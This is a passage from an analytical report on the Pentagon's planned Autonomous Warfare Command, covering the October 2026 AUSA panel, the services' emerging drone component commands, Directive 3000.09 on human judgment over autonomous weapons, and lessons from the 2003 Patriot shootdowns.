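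Much of the case for a single command depends on this comparison, but autonomous systems are not separated from the rest of the military the way special operations forces are. Special operations forces are a distinct group of units, and "special operations-peculiar" equipment is whatever they need that other troops do not, though the boundary is sometimes disputed. An infantry squad's reconnaissance drone, a robotic minesweeper and an unmanned supply truck have some software in common, but each belongs with different people and tactics. If the command takes them all, Deptula's objection is hard to answer. If it takes only units built around drones, such as attack-drone battalions or squadrons of robotic boats, the special operations model fits much better, but most of the military's autonomous equipment would remain with the services.

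Where the boundary lies also determines who pays. Hegseth wants the command to have its own budget, and unless Congress adds money, that budget will most likely come from the services. Because Feinberg has the power to settle disputes over drone funding, the Pentagon can end such arguments quickly. Personnel are harder to divide because Congress sets the size of each service. Every sailor who joins the new command's staff or drone units is one the Navy cannot put on a ship unless Congress raises the Navy's total.

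Critics outside the Pentagon worry more about waste. A former official told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially". Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense, said the command's purpose, by Hegseth's own admission, was to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". Murphy's claim overstates what Hegseth said. Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible and wanted decisions made closer to the front. Combat trials can expose faults that a test range would miss.

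Murphy nevertheless has a point about oversight, because under the June memo the same office buys the drones, writes their safety standards and decides when they are ready for mass production. The law requires major weapons programs to undergo independent operational testing before full production, but many cheap drones fall below the threshold. A civilian assistant secretary oversees Special Operations Command's use of its buying powers, and Congress created that post in the same law as the command. Hegseth announced no equivalent at Quantico, although Congress could require one when it writes the legislation he needs.

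## What was said at the panel on October 14, 2026

The session was due to start at 10 a.m. at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center, according to Defense News, which streamed it live. In the official transcript carried by Targeted News Service, an announcer opens by calling the session "the Department of War's panel" and introducing Owen West as chief executive of Project Agincourt and direct reporting portfolio manager. Hegseth had named West and Max Strasiser together at Quantico to run the portfolio manager's office, but the introduction makes clear that West is the portfolio manager.

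West therefore moderated a discussion of his own project, alongside the man who had put him in charge of it and three service secretaries whose drone purchases he can direct. All six people in the announced line-up held civilian posts. The line-up included no regional commanders, although retired general David Deptula's objection to the command is largely about them, and no members of Congress, although the plan needs legislation.

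The other panelists all had a direct interest in the new command's boundaries. Troy Meink's department had kept its largest drone program, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, out of West's portfolio. Adam Telle's Army was already reorganizing. The day before the panel, Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an October 1 memo had directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

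Derrick Anderson's office oversees Special Operations Command, which housed DAWG. During the AUSA meeting, senior officials revealed that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, also inside Special Operations Command, had absorbed DAWG. This comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes Breaking Defense's coverage.

Two of the panelists, Hegseth and Hung Cao, made the statements that reached the headlines.

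### The protest

Six people interrupted the early part of the roughly hour-long panel. Sampson (2026), in *‘You’re a coward’*, reported that they condemned the US war with Iran and referred to the humanitarian crisis in Gaza. One told Hegseth that he was "not a warrior" but a coward. Another shouted, "You're killing my family." As security staff pushed the last protester out of the packed ballroom, he called Hegseth a war criminal and a Nazi and promised to see him at The Hague, the seat of the International Criminal Court.

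Hegseth joked about the first protester, saying, "She thinks highly of me." He seemed more irritated as the interruptions went on, and said there appeared to be "a bit of a tactic". After one interruption, a handful of spectators chanted "USA" until the panelists resumed.

The panel continued after each interruption by protesters, so Sampson's claim that they "derailed" it is too strong. The protesters objected to the wars and to Hegseth's part in them. None of the shouts she quoted was about drones or autonomous weapons.

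### "Generational change"

The phrase "generational change" comes from the headline of Myers and Tucker's Defense One report, where it describes the Autonomous Warfare Command. In the headline, Hegseth and the service secretaries discuss the change together, and the phrase is not attributed to any one of them. Hegseth seems the most likely speaker, because Breaking Defense quoted him using the word "generational" at the same meeting.

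Breaking Defense's quotation is about something else. According to *Media Monitor*, Hegseth used a keynote address at AUSA to highlight autonomy and what he called a "generational" defense investment. His scheduled appearance was the panel, so the "keynote" and the panel are probably the same event. But one phrase is about how the military is organized, while the other is about money. A reader who merges them could conclude that the new command comes with a generational budget, although Hegseth had announced no budget for it.

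Calling the Autonomous Warfare Command "generational" is fair if Congress grants it the powers Hegseth listed at Quantico. Without them, it will be one more functional command that depends on the services for its equipment. The military has gained four combatant commands since 2002, but a new command with powers like those of Special Operations Command is much rarer.

The word also fits the career paths Hegseth wants, because officers usually need more than twenty years to become colonels. A lieutenant who enters one of the new specialties in 2027 would reach that rank around 2049, so the command's first several commanders will have to come from other fields.

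Most of the drone money that the Pentagon wanted for fiscal 2027 still depended on a reconciliation bill. At the same AUSA meeting, General Clark, who leads U.S. Army Pacific, named a continuing resolution (CR) as his "biggest challenge". "We have more experience operating under CR than we do with an appropriation," he said, as quoted in *Media Monitor*. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that funds the government at roughly the previous year's level when Congress has not passed a full budget. It generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs or raising production rates, which holds up spending such as a large expansion of drone purchases.

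### The promise of component commands

The source for Hegseth's promise is a paraphrase in the same Defense One article: "Each of the services will also stand up a component command." "Stand up" means "establish" in military usage. The paraphrase includes no date, size, rank or location.

Part of what Hegseth promised would happen anyway, because a service with units in a joint command needs a headquarters there to look after them. He went further by including every service, whatever it ends up contributing.

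The promise also bears on the Air & Space Forces Association's objection to separating drones from crewed aircraft. An airman in an Air Force component remains in the Air Force, with its schools, promotion boards and colleagues, so drone crews and pilots are less likely to be separated. The promise does not settle who decides which drones to build. It also does not resolve Deptula's worry about who gives the orders in a battle, because a component takes its operational orders from the joint commander above it.

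Hegseth can have the service secretaries set up these headquarters without new legislation, but at AUSA he made only a spoken commitment. The Army's October 1 memo is a written order, but it predates the panel and concerns the Army's own new command.

### The unmanned vessel with the *Theodore Roosevelt*

Cao announced that the carrier strike group of the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts) had deployed with an unmanned surface vessel. He called the vessel "medium-sized", but in the next sentence he said that no strike group had deployed with a "large-size" one before. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that several Navy spokespersons did not clarify which model it was when asked, and that Pentagon officials referred the question back to the Navy.

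The Navy used "medium" and "large" as names for separate programs. The Congressional Research Service describes the medium vessel as 45 to 190 feet long and intended mainly for sensors and electronic warfare, and the large one as 200 to 300 feet long and intended mainly for missiles. In 2025 the Navy merged the two programs into the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which can carry weapons or sensors in containers. Cao may have meant only that the vessel was large compared with the small robotic boats the Navy already uses.

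It was probably a Seahawk. Σταύρου (2026), in *USS Theodore Roosevelt*, an article on the Greek site Onalert, identified it as a Seahawk built by the American company Leidos. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) carried a photograph of a Seahawk, but this is weaker evidence because editors often illustrate such stories with the closest picture they have. The Seahawk and the older Sea Hunter were the original prototypes for the medium program, and the Navy received them for regular fleet missions this year. When Vincent asked whether either was with the *Roosevelt*, a source at Leidos also referred her to the Navy, which now owns both. Both vessels are about 130 feet long, so if the identification is right, "medium-sized" was the accurate description.

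Cao called the vessel a "force multiplier" and added, "Imagine having more guns out there," but he did not establish that this vessel carries any. The Sea Hunter began as a research project for tracking submarines, and both prototypes have mostly been used to test navigation and sensors. An unarmed vessel could still help a strike group by watching an area that a destroyer would otherwise have to cover, or by drawing an enemy's attention away from the carrier. If the Navy has armed this vessel, the Pentagon's rules on human judgment would apply to its weapons.

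The date is doubtful too. Cao said the group "just deployed on October 8", but Campbell (2026), in *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes 5th aircraft carrier to support Iran war operations*, had already reported the carrier's deployment on September 28, and Vincent also put its departure from California in late September. A Navy photograph shows the carrier arriving on October 16 in Yokosuka, Japan, about 9,000 kilometers from southern California. If it had left on October 8, it would have had to average well over 25 knots. October 8 may have been the day the unmanned vessel joined the group, or Cao may have misspoken.

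Before this "first", the Navy had already sent large unmanned vessels across the Pacific. In 2023, the Sea Hunter, the Seahawk and two bigger ships, the Ranger and the Mariner, spent about five months on an experimental voyage that included Japan and Australia. Cao claims that one has now left as part of a carrier group bound for a real conflict. That would be a meaningful step, because the group's commander would have to plan around the vessel's fuel, repairs and radio links for months. On the day of the panel, the carrier had not yet reached the Middle East, so this step was still untested.

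A week later, Servello (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *The Navy Is Making Progress on Unmanned Vessels*, that after years of testing and debate the Navy was "starting to show what these systems can do". That is more cautious than Cao's description, and a fair one for a vessel on its way to a first real mission.

### The Strait of Hormuz examples

Cao also gave two examples of completed work, both from the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman. In the first, the Navy used a Corsair, a 24-foot unmanned boat made by the Texas company Saronic, to rescue the pilot and gunner of a downed helicopter. A crewed rescue boat would have put more people within range of Iranian weapons. A Corsair can also navigate by itself, but the rescue is weak evidence for the value of that ability, because a remotely steered boat would have been just as useful to the two aviators.

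His second example was mine clearance with unmanned underwater vehicles. In a typical operation, a torpedo-shaped vehicle travels back and forth over a strip of seabed, scanning it with sonar. Software or an analyst picks out the objects that look like mines. Another vehicle or a diver then inspects each one and destroys any mines with an explosive charge. The work is slow, and crewed ships doing it are easy targets.

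Cao then said that mine clearance "can't be done in an uncontested area" without such vehicles. The claim as Vincent quoted it is wrong, because navies have cleared uncontested waters with crewed minesweepers, helicopters and divers for generations. Cao almost certainly meant a *contested* area, where an enemy can shoot at the people clearing mines. Even then "can't" is an exaggeration, but the risk to crews is a good reason to send machines.

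Neither example involved a robot choosing a target. Both took place under the existing arrangement, in which the Navy supplies the equipment and Central Command runs operations in the region. Cao was speaking in support of the new command, but his examples fit its critics' view that drones do well when they stay with the sailors who need them. A supporter could reply that one rescue and one clearance effort are little evidence of whether the Navy can produce thousands of such boats and train thousands of people to use them. Replicator had failed because of that problem.

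## The component commands the services are to create

Under Hegseth's plan, each service would create a component command to do much of the training and equipping of drone units for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The new command's powers are modeled on those of U.S. Special Operations Command, which is the best guide to how this arrangement might work.

### A soldier in Army Special Operations Command

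Army Special Operations Command, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, is the Army's component of U.S. Special Operations Command. Its units include the Special Forces (Green Berets), the 75th Ranger Regiment and a helicopter regiment that flies these troops at night.

The Army recruits a future Special Forces sergeant, pays the sergeant's salary, housing allowance and eventual pension, and provides the same basic and infantry training that other infantry soldiers receive. The component's school at Fort Bragg then selects candidates and teaches those who pass, usually for a year or more, to work in small teams with foreign forces.

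The Army pays for the sergeant's rifle, helmet and uniform. Special Operations Command uses its own budget to buy the sights and suppressors that turn the standard rifle into the special operations version.

The component's commander is under two lines of authority. Administrative control, which covers matters such as promotion, discipline and personnel records, comes from the Secretary of the Army. The head of Special Operations Command has authority over how the component organizes its units and prepares them for missions. If the sergeant's team deploys to Jordan, a third headquarters, Central Command's special operations staff, takes charge of the mission. Army Special Operations Command trains the team and has another ready when that team comes home, but it does not run the team's operations in Jordan.

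An Army drone operator under the new command could have a similar career. The operator would remain a soldier, compete with other soldiers for promotion and fly missions for a regional commander. The Autonomous Warfare Command would set the training standards and pay for some of the equipment.

Special Operations Command mostly adds specialized items to what the services supply. Deciding how much equipment the Autonomous Warfare Command would pay for is harder, because an attack-drone battalion's main equipment is the drone itself, and an ordinary infantry company may fly the same model. If the Army buys every model in common use, the component will depend on the Army's budget for its most important weapon, and Hegseth wants to reduce that kind of dependence. If the command buys them, it will also be supplying much of the regular Army.

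The four special operations components started at different times. The Navy's opened on the same day as the parent command, April 16, 1987. The Army set up its present component in December 1989. The Air Force created its own in May 1990 by renaming the 23rd Air Force, a headquarters that already had the aircraft and crews.

The Marine Corps did not create its component of U.S. Special Operations Command until February 2006, almost nineteen years after the command was established. Marine leaders in the 1980s did not want to hand over units, preferring to keep their people in the Corps' own task forces, which combine infantry, aircraft and logistics under one Marine commander. After September 11, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted more special operations troops. The Marines sent a trial detachment of about 90 people to Iraq with Navy SEALs in 2004, and Rumsfeld approved a full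 component the next year.

Even then, enlisted Marines in the component had no permanent job specialty of their own until 2011. Many went back to ordinary units after a few years, and the component had to train replacements.

Hegseth wants every service to take part in the new command. He can order a reluctant service to open a headquarters, which the Marines did not do for Special Operations Command in 1987, but he will have a harder time making it send its best people there. On careers, at least, the Army is ahead of where the Marines were in 2006, because it already has job codes for drone and robotics specialists.

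### The Army's new command

Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, signed a memo on October 1, the day after Hegseth's speech at Quantico. The memo is titled "Army Autonomous Initiatives", according to Demarest's *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026). Scanlon reported that Telle wrote that he was acting on guidance from the speech.

In the memo, Telle told the Army's vice chief of staff to set up a new headquarters, officially named the U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) uses a shorter name for the same headquarters, and *LaNeve to industry* (Sampson, 2026) leaves off the word "Command".

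Telle also gave orders about units, people and purchasing. The Army staff is to work out quickly how autonomous systems will fit into at least six existing types of unit: aviation, armor, fires (artillery, rockets and missiles), sustainment, engineer and training. Personnel officials are to add positions for drone and robotics specialists to "all applicable Army units". The Army already had both jobs, 15X for enlisted soldiers who operate small unmanned aircraft and 390A for robotics technicians, who are warrant officers (technical experts ranking between enlisted soldiers and other officers). In August, the Army had described 15X as its newest role.

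Telle ordered the creation of a Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Autonomy, with sole authority within the Army to buy its priority autonomous systems. These systems include robotic artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems and machines that clear minefields. The Army put its weapons buying under six such executives in 2025, so this would be a seventh.

Demarest reported that the executive is to focus on these systems in the current fiscal year, while Scanlon gave fiscal 2028 as the deadline for buying and fielding them. Both may be right if purchasing starts now and deliveries follow. Fiscal 2028 ends in September 2028, almost a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to open, so the Army could meet its deadline and the command could still lack some of the equipment on its first day.

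The new executive's "sole authority" will be limited because Owen West, the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, can direct the services' drone purchases. In many cases, the executive will be carrying out West's decisions.

The Army already has a program office for "mission autonomy", activated earlier in 2026, which works autonomous technology into weapons programs across the service. According to the U.S. Army, Major General Clair Gill said at the activation ceremony that the office's teams would work with "every portfolio in our Army". Scanlon found nothing in the memo or the Army's press release on whether this office will move under the new executive. If it does not, companies selling autonomy software to the Army may have to deal with two offices instead of the single one Telle wanted.

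Telle left open who would lead FASCOM, where it would be and when it would start. An Army spokesperson, Colonel Marty Meiners, told Defense News that details of its structure, command and mission would come "at a future date".

At AUSA on October 13, the day before Hegseth's panel, the acting Army chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, announced that he was turning an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, into FASCOM, the Army's new autonomy command. Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*, reported that a three-star general would lead it but that the Army had not said who. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who heads Futures and Concepts Command, has the right rank and is an obvious candidate.

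Given the conversion, FASCOM will probably be based at Fort Eustis, Virginia, where Futures and Concepts Command held its activation ceremony in February 2026. The Army also designated Fort Rucker, Alabama, its main aviation base, as a center of excellence for unmanned aircraft, but that is a separate decision from where to put the headquarters.

FASCOM inherits the Army's Futures and Concepts Command. According to Military Times' *Army marks elevation of futures and concepts to full command* (2026), that command worked out how the Army should organize its units years from now, what capabilities they would need and how they would fight. It had been a full command only since October 2025. Borgeson (2026), in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*, recorded McCurry unfurling its flag at the ceremony. Eight months later, the command had a new name.

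LaNeve assigned FASCOM to develop autonomous capabilities for the corps, a formation of several divisions, usually with tens of thousands of soldiers. He said "this goes beyond drones" and mentioned units for robotic artillery and boats, armored reconnaissance, breaching and aerial surveillance. Others would pair crewed helicopters with drones so that pilots could use the drones' sensors to find targets beyond the horizon. Some of the Army's new robotics technicians, the first of whom graduated in early October, will go to experimental units that FASCOM supports.

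### Whether FASCOM is a component

Myers described the body as the Army's "component organization" under the Autonomous Warfare Command. Scanlon, Demarest and Lawrence presented it as the Army's own command, which Telle ordered in response to Hegseth's plans. A component, unlike an Army command, has to take operational direction from a joint commander.

Myers is probably right about the intention. Telle acted one day after Hegseth's speech and cited it. Army officials also very likely knew by October 13 what Hegseth would promise the next morning. But FASCOM cannot formally be a component yet, because the command it would belong to does not exist.

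The headquarters LaNeve renamed would also be an odd component in its present form, because it mainly designs units. When the Air Force renamed the 23rd Air Force in 1990, it gave Special Operations Command a headquarters with aircraft and crews ready to fly. The Army headquarters oversees the Combat Capabilities Development Command, which runs many of the Army's laboratories, and the Joint Modernization Command, which tests new equipment and ideas in exercises. It also oversees the Medical Research and Development Command, whose work on infectious diseases or blood products has no obvious place under a four-star officer responsible for drones.

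These subordinates also make the size of the future component hard to predict. FASCOM has thousands of scientists and engineers if the laboratories are included, but it might otherwise be a staff of planners with a few experimental units.

The Army's Transformation and Training Command, a four-star headquarters formed in 2025 to combine training with modernization, oversaw Futures and Concepts Command, but it is unclear whether FASCOM's commander will also answer to it. If so, that three-star officer would have two four-star superiors with different priorities, answering to Transformation and Training Command for designing the Army and to the Autonomous Warfare Command for supplying drone units. The head of Army Special Operations Command also answers to the Army and to a joint commander, but long practice and a separate budget have made it fairly clear who is responsible for what.

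The Army could avoid much of this by setting up a smaller component inside FASCOM, with the drone battalions and the people who train them, and leaving the laboratories and long-range planning outside it. That would also suit Telle's plans for autonomous systems, which he ordered the Army to build into armor, artillery and engineer units. Most of those units would fight under regional commanders. FASCOM's design work would cover a robotic minesweeper in an engineer battalion, for example, but the minesweeper would not belong to the Autonomous Warfare Command.

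### The Navy's drone center

The Navy opened a drone organization, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center, on September 24, six days before Hegseth announced the command. The center is at Joint Expeditionary Base Little Creek in Virginia. In *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*, Harper (2026) traced the idea to Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, who had said in April that he wanted such a center. Caudle explained its purpose in a message to the fleet on the day it opened.

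The Navy has other warfighting development centers, each for a different kind of warfare. The best known is the aviation center at Fallon, Nevada, which runs the TOPGUN course for fighter pilots. These centers write tactics, train instructors and test new ideas, while fleet commanders keep control of the ships and squadrons.

Caudle gave the new center three main missions: developing ways to fight with unmanned systems, training sailors and testing equipment. The tests are to take place in realistic conditions, including jamming that weakens or cuts communications. A robotic boat that works well in a demonstration may stop being useful once its operators lose contact with it. Caudle wrote that failing systems will be "improved, redirected, or stopped".

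Rear Admiral Melvin Smith commands the center, which he said would give the Navy's work on flying, surface and undersea drones "a single home". The center is open, but Smith is still drawing up a phased plan for its structure, its relations with other commands and the resources it needs.

A later decision could make it the Navy's component, but Caudle designed it to spread knowledge of drones through the whole fleet. He complained that the Navy had spent years experimenting with them in separate communities, laboratories and purchasing offices, much of it independently. The Navy would improve its corps of robotics specialists, he wrote, but robotic warfare "cannot remain the expertise of a small community".

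Hegseth, by contrast, wants a joint command with its own career paths. The two aims are partly compatible, since specialists are well placed to teach the rest of the fleet. But they would conflict over assignments, because an experienced robotics sailor could not serve on a destroyer, spreading the skill through the fleet as Caudle wants, while also specializing further in a unit of the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Hegseth wants.

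To turn the center into a component like those in special operations, the Navy would also have to give it forces. Squadrons in the Pacific Fleet operate many of the Navy's robotic vessels. Moving some of them under Smith would be a much larger change than renaming the center, and fleet commanders might resist it. The Navy could instead leave the center as a school and test organization and set up a separate headquarters to deal with the joint command.

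### The Navy's purchasing office

The Navy changed its drone purchasing before it opened the center. On August 5 it removed Rebecca Gassler as portfolio acquisition executive for robotic and autonomous systems, eight months after appointing her. Barrett (2026) reported in *Navy removes the head of its drone program* that Christopher Miller would take over her post.

On the same day, the Navy created a second post, a direct reporting portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, and appointed Miller to it in an acting capacity. Miller was to report to William Toti, who was performing the duties of the Navy's under secretary. Miller's title is easily confused with West's, but West is the portfolio manager for the whole Pentagon, while Miller's post covers only the Department of the Navy.

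The Navy justified the new post by citing "years of fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices" that had slowed delivery. Gassler had been in office for eight months and could not have caused years of fragmentation, so this reason explains the reorganization better than Gassler's removal.

Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao then announced on October 13, the day before the AUSA panel, that he had appointed Miller portfolio acquisition executive, Vincent reported. Miller already had the job, according to Barrett, so the announcement may have made permanent an arrangement that dated from August. It is less clear whether Miller also remained acting portfolio manager.

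Miller's office is a poor candidate for a component command because it buys vessels, aircraft and software, while a component needs a commander who can prepare units and send them to a joint force. A Navy component for drones could rely on Miller's office for standard equipment, just as Army Special Operations Command relies on the Army's buyers for ordinary rifles.

The center and the office have to cooperate. If Smith's testers find that a boat loses its way under jamming, Miller's staff must either get the manufacturer to fix it or stop buying it. Caudle and Cao have separated the two jobs, while Hegseth argues for bringing purchasing and operations together. Separating them has an advantage, though, because the people who test a boat are not the ones who chose it.

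### The Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Space Force

It is unclear whether the Marine Corps has begun to plan a component. Its Attack Drone Team at Quantico, a training and experimental unit formed in January 2025, develops tactics for small armed drones and teaches them to other Marines. The team's only connection to the new command is that both deal with drones. The Marines could again use the reasoning that long kept them out of Special Operations Command, because a drone that scouts for a Marine infantry battalion is most useful if it stays with that battalion.

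No announcement of an Air Force component has been found. An experimental Air Force unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, is working out how pilots should fight alongside the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones. That pairing is a reason to keep the drones in fighter wings.

The Air Force's contribution will depend heavily on how Hegseth and Congress define the command's scope. If the command takes all large unmanned aircraft, the Air Force component could receive the Reapers and their crews. If it takes only highly autonomous aircraft and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft stay with the fighters, the Air Force may have little to send.

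No Space Force component is publicly known either. Moving the service's navigation or missile-warning satellites into a drone command would make little sense, even though all of its satellites are unmanned. A Space Force component would more likely be a small staff that helps drone units get the satellite communications and navigation signals they need. The service's component in Korea shows that a small headquarters can satisfy a promise to include every service.

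The Pentagon set deadlines for the services in a November 30 memo. As of mid-October, only the Army had ordered the creation of an organization that a news report had identified as a component. The table shows the situation at that time.

| Service | Body | Founding document | Leader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM) | Telle's memo of October 1, 2026 | A three-star general, not named; McCurry led the predecessor | Likely component; the Army is converting an existing command |
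| Navy | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center | Caudle's message of September 24, 2026 | Rear Admiral Melvin Smith | Open but incomplete; might become a component |
| Navy | Purchasing office for robotic and autonomous systems | Gassler's appointment dates from December 2025; Navy memo of August 2026 added the second post | Christopher Miller | Operating; unlikely to become a component |
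| Marine Corps | None found | None found | None found | Plans unclear |
| Air Force | None found | None found | None found | No announcement found |
| Space Force | None found | None found | None found | No announcement found |

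## Human control over the weapons

It is unclear whether the AUSA panelists discussed human decisions to use force. In their best-known statements, they discussed organization and equipment but did not explain when a person would have to approve an attack by one of the new command's weapons. Hung Cao came closest when he imagined "more guns" at sea. The Pentagon has a rule on this, which applies no matter which headquarters owns the weapon.

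### Directive 3000.09

The rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks approved the current one, which took effect on January 25, 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive is internal policy, not law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without congressional approval.

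DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quoted DOD Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The distinction depends on who picks the target, so the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves into a vehicle their pilot has marked are semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a valley and attacks whichever truck it finds is autonomous, even though the two may look the same and share most of their software.

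The directive requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often describe it in those ways. US diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment could mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander's order sending drones to hunt tanks for an hour might therefore meet the standard in an empty desert but not over a town.

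Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But that flexibility also makes the standard difficult to enforce, because two officers could disagree about what is appropriate without either clearly breaking the rule.

The review of new weapons is more concrete. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They review it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander has set, and that if it can't, it breaks off the attack or asks the operator for further input. Lawyers must also review the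 weapon.

Many weapons are exempt from these officials' review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun. The deputy secretary of defense, now Stephen Feinberg, can also waive the review for urgent military need. Feinberg supervises Owen West's drone-buying office, so the official who can waive the review also has the most direct interest in fast deliveries.

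It is hard to tell how well the review works or how often it happens. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. When the Pentagon revised the policy in 2023, it added a working group to support the senior reviewers, but Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that the approval requirements stayed the same. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program, called the whole revision "a clarification, not a major change." Later that year, DefenseScoop asked repeatedly about reviews under the new version and learned little.

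The review does not suit Project Agincourt's method well, because engineers may revise a drone several times while a unit is using it. Under the 2023 directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings create fundamentally different risks. An engineer near the front could install new software in an afternoon. Software that helps a drone fly through jamming probably would not need a new review, but software that lets it choose its own target when it loses contact with the pilot probably would.

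No public document appears to give the Autonomous Warfare Command a part in the review. The directive is older than the command, and the November 30 guidance from Project Agincourt's leaders, reported by Vincent, is an internal memo. If Congress lets the command buy its own weapons, the command would probably submit them for review as the services do, leaving the decision with the same senior officials.

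### The rewrite ordered in June

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The deadline for the update was September 3, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. On September 16, Military Times still described the 2023 version as the rule, and no replacement is publicly known.

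The Pentagon had already begun to loosen other limits. In January it adopted a policy that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's measures against the company in February and March "unprecedented". If "any lawful use" is the limit, the company has little ground for refusing to let its models be used in autonomous weapons that a directive permits.

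Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the hurry. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the danger to American troops was one of Gallego's main concerns. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the letter contained six questions, with answers due by June 26. One was about preventing friendly fire, and another was whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases.

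Outside experts disagreed about how much of the directive to change. CSIS wanted the directive's definition to cover software that commands weapons as well as weapons themselves, so that the rule would apply to any AI agent whose actions can lead to a death. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for a more modest update.

The CSIS proposal would close a gap, because a program that sends twenty simple drones to twenty targets makes the important choice, while each drone only goes where the program directs it. But it is hard to decide which software the proposal should cover. Software that ranks satellite images can also lead to a death several steps later, and three senior officials could not personally review every update to it.

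Congress could make parts of the directive harder to change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill did not specify what human judgment should involve, so Hegseth could still have interpreted the directive's central phrase. A separate Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is dated June 8, three days after Trump's order.

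### The Patriot shootdowns

A week before the panel, Tucker (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command was "not starting from scratch" and had two precedents: the Patriot air defense system and Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software.

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. In automatic mode, it fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it.

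Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of March 22, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

British investigators found that Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit a returning aircraft. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check with a higher headquarters. They believed a missile was coming at them and had very little time to decide.

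American investigators concluded that Patriot had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so quickly trusting the software was far more dangerous than the designers had assumed. The board recommended giving operators more control.

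*Patriot Wars*, a study by the Army psychologist John Hawley for the think tank Center for a New American Security, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. Hawley especially criticized the idea that automation makes the operator's job easy. Someone who watches a screen for hours while nothing happens must suddenly notice that the software is wrong, understand why and overrule it. That takes more expertise than following set routines, which is mostly what the Army had trained its crews to do.

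These crews had the power to stop the system, which is what people usually mean by human control. And a new weapon like Patriot might not need the senior review, because the directive exempts many supervised defenses against sudden attacks. So the lesson for the Autonomous Warfare Command is mainly about training, which Hegseth wants it to have authority over. For example, it could make drone crews practice with software that sometimes misidentifies targets, and fail those who never question it. But such exercises take time, and Hegseth wants to get drones to units quickly.

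### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. Palantir, an American software company, makes the current version. Because people approve the strikes, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. It can still influence which targets those people see and how long they spend on each.

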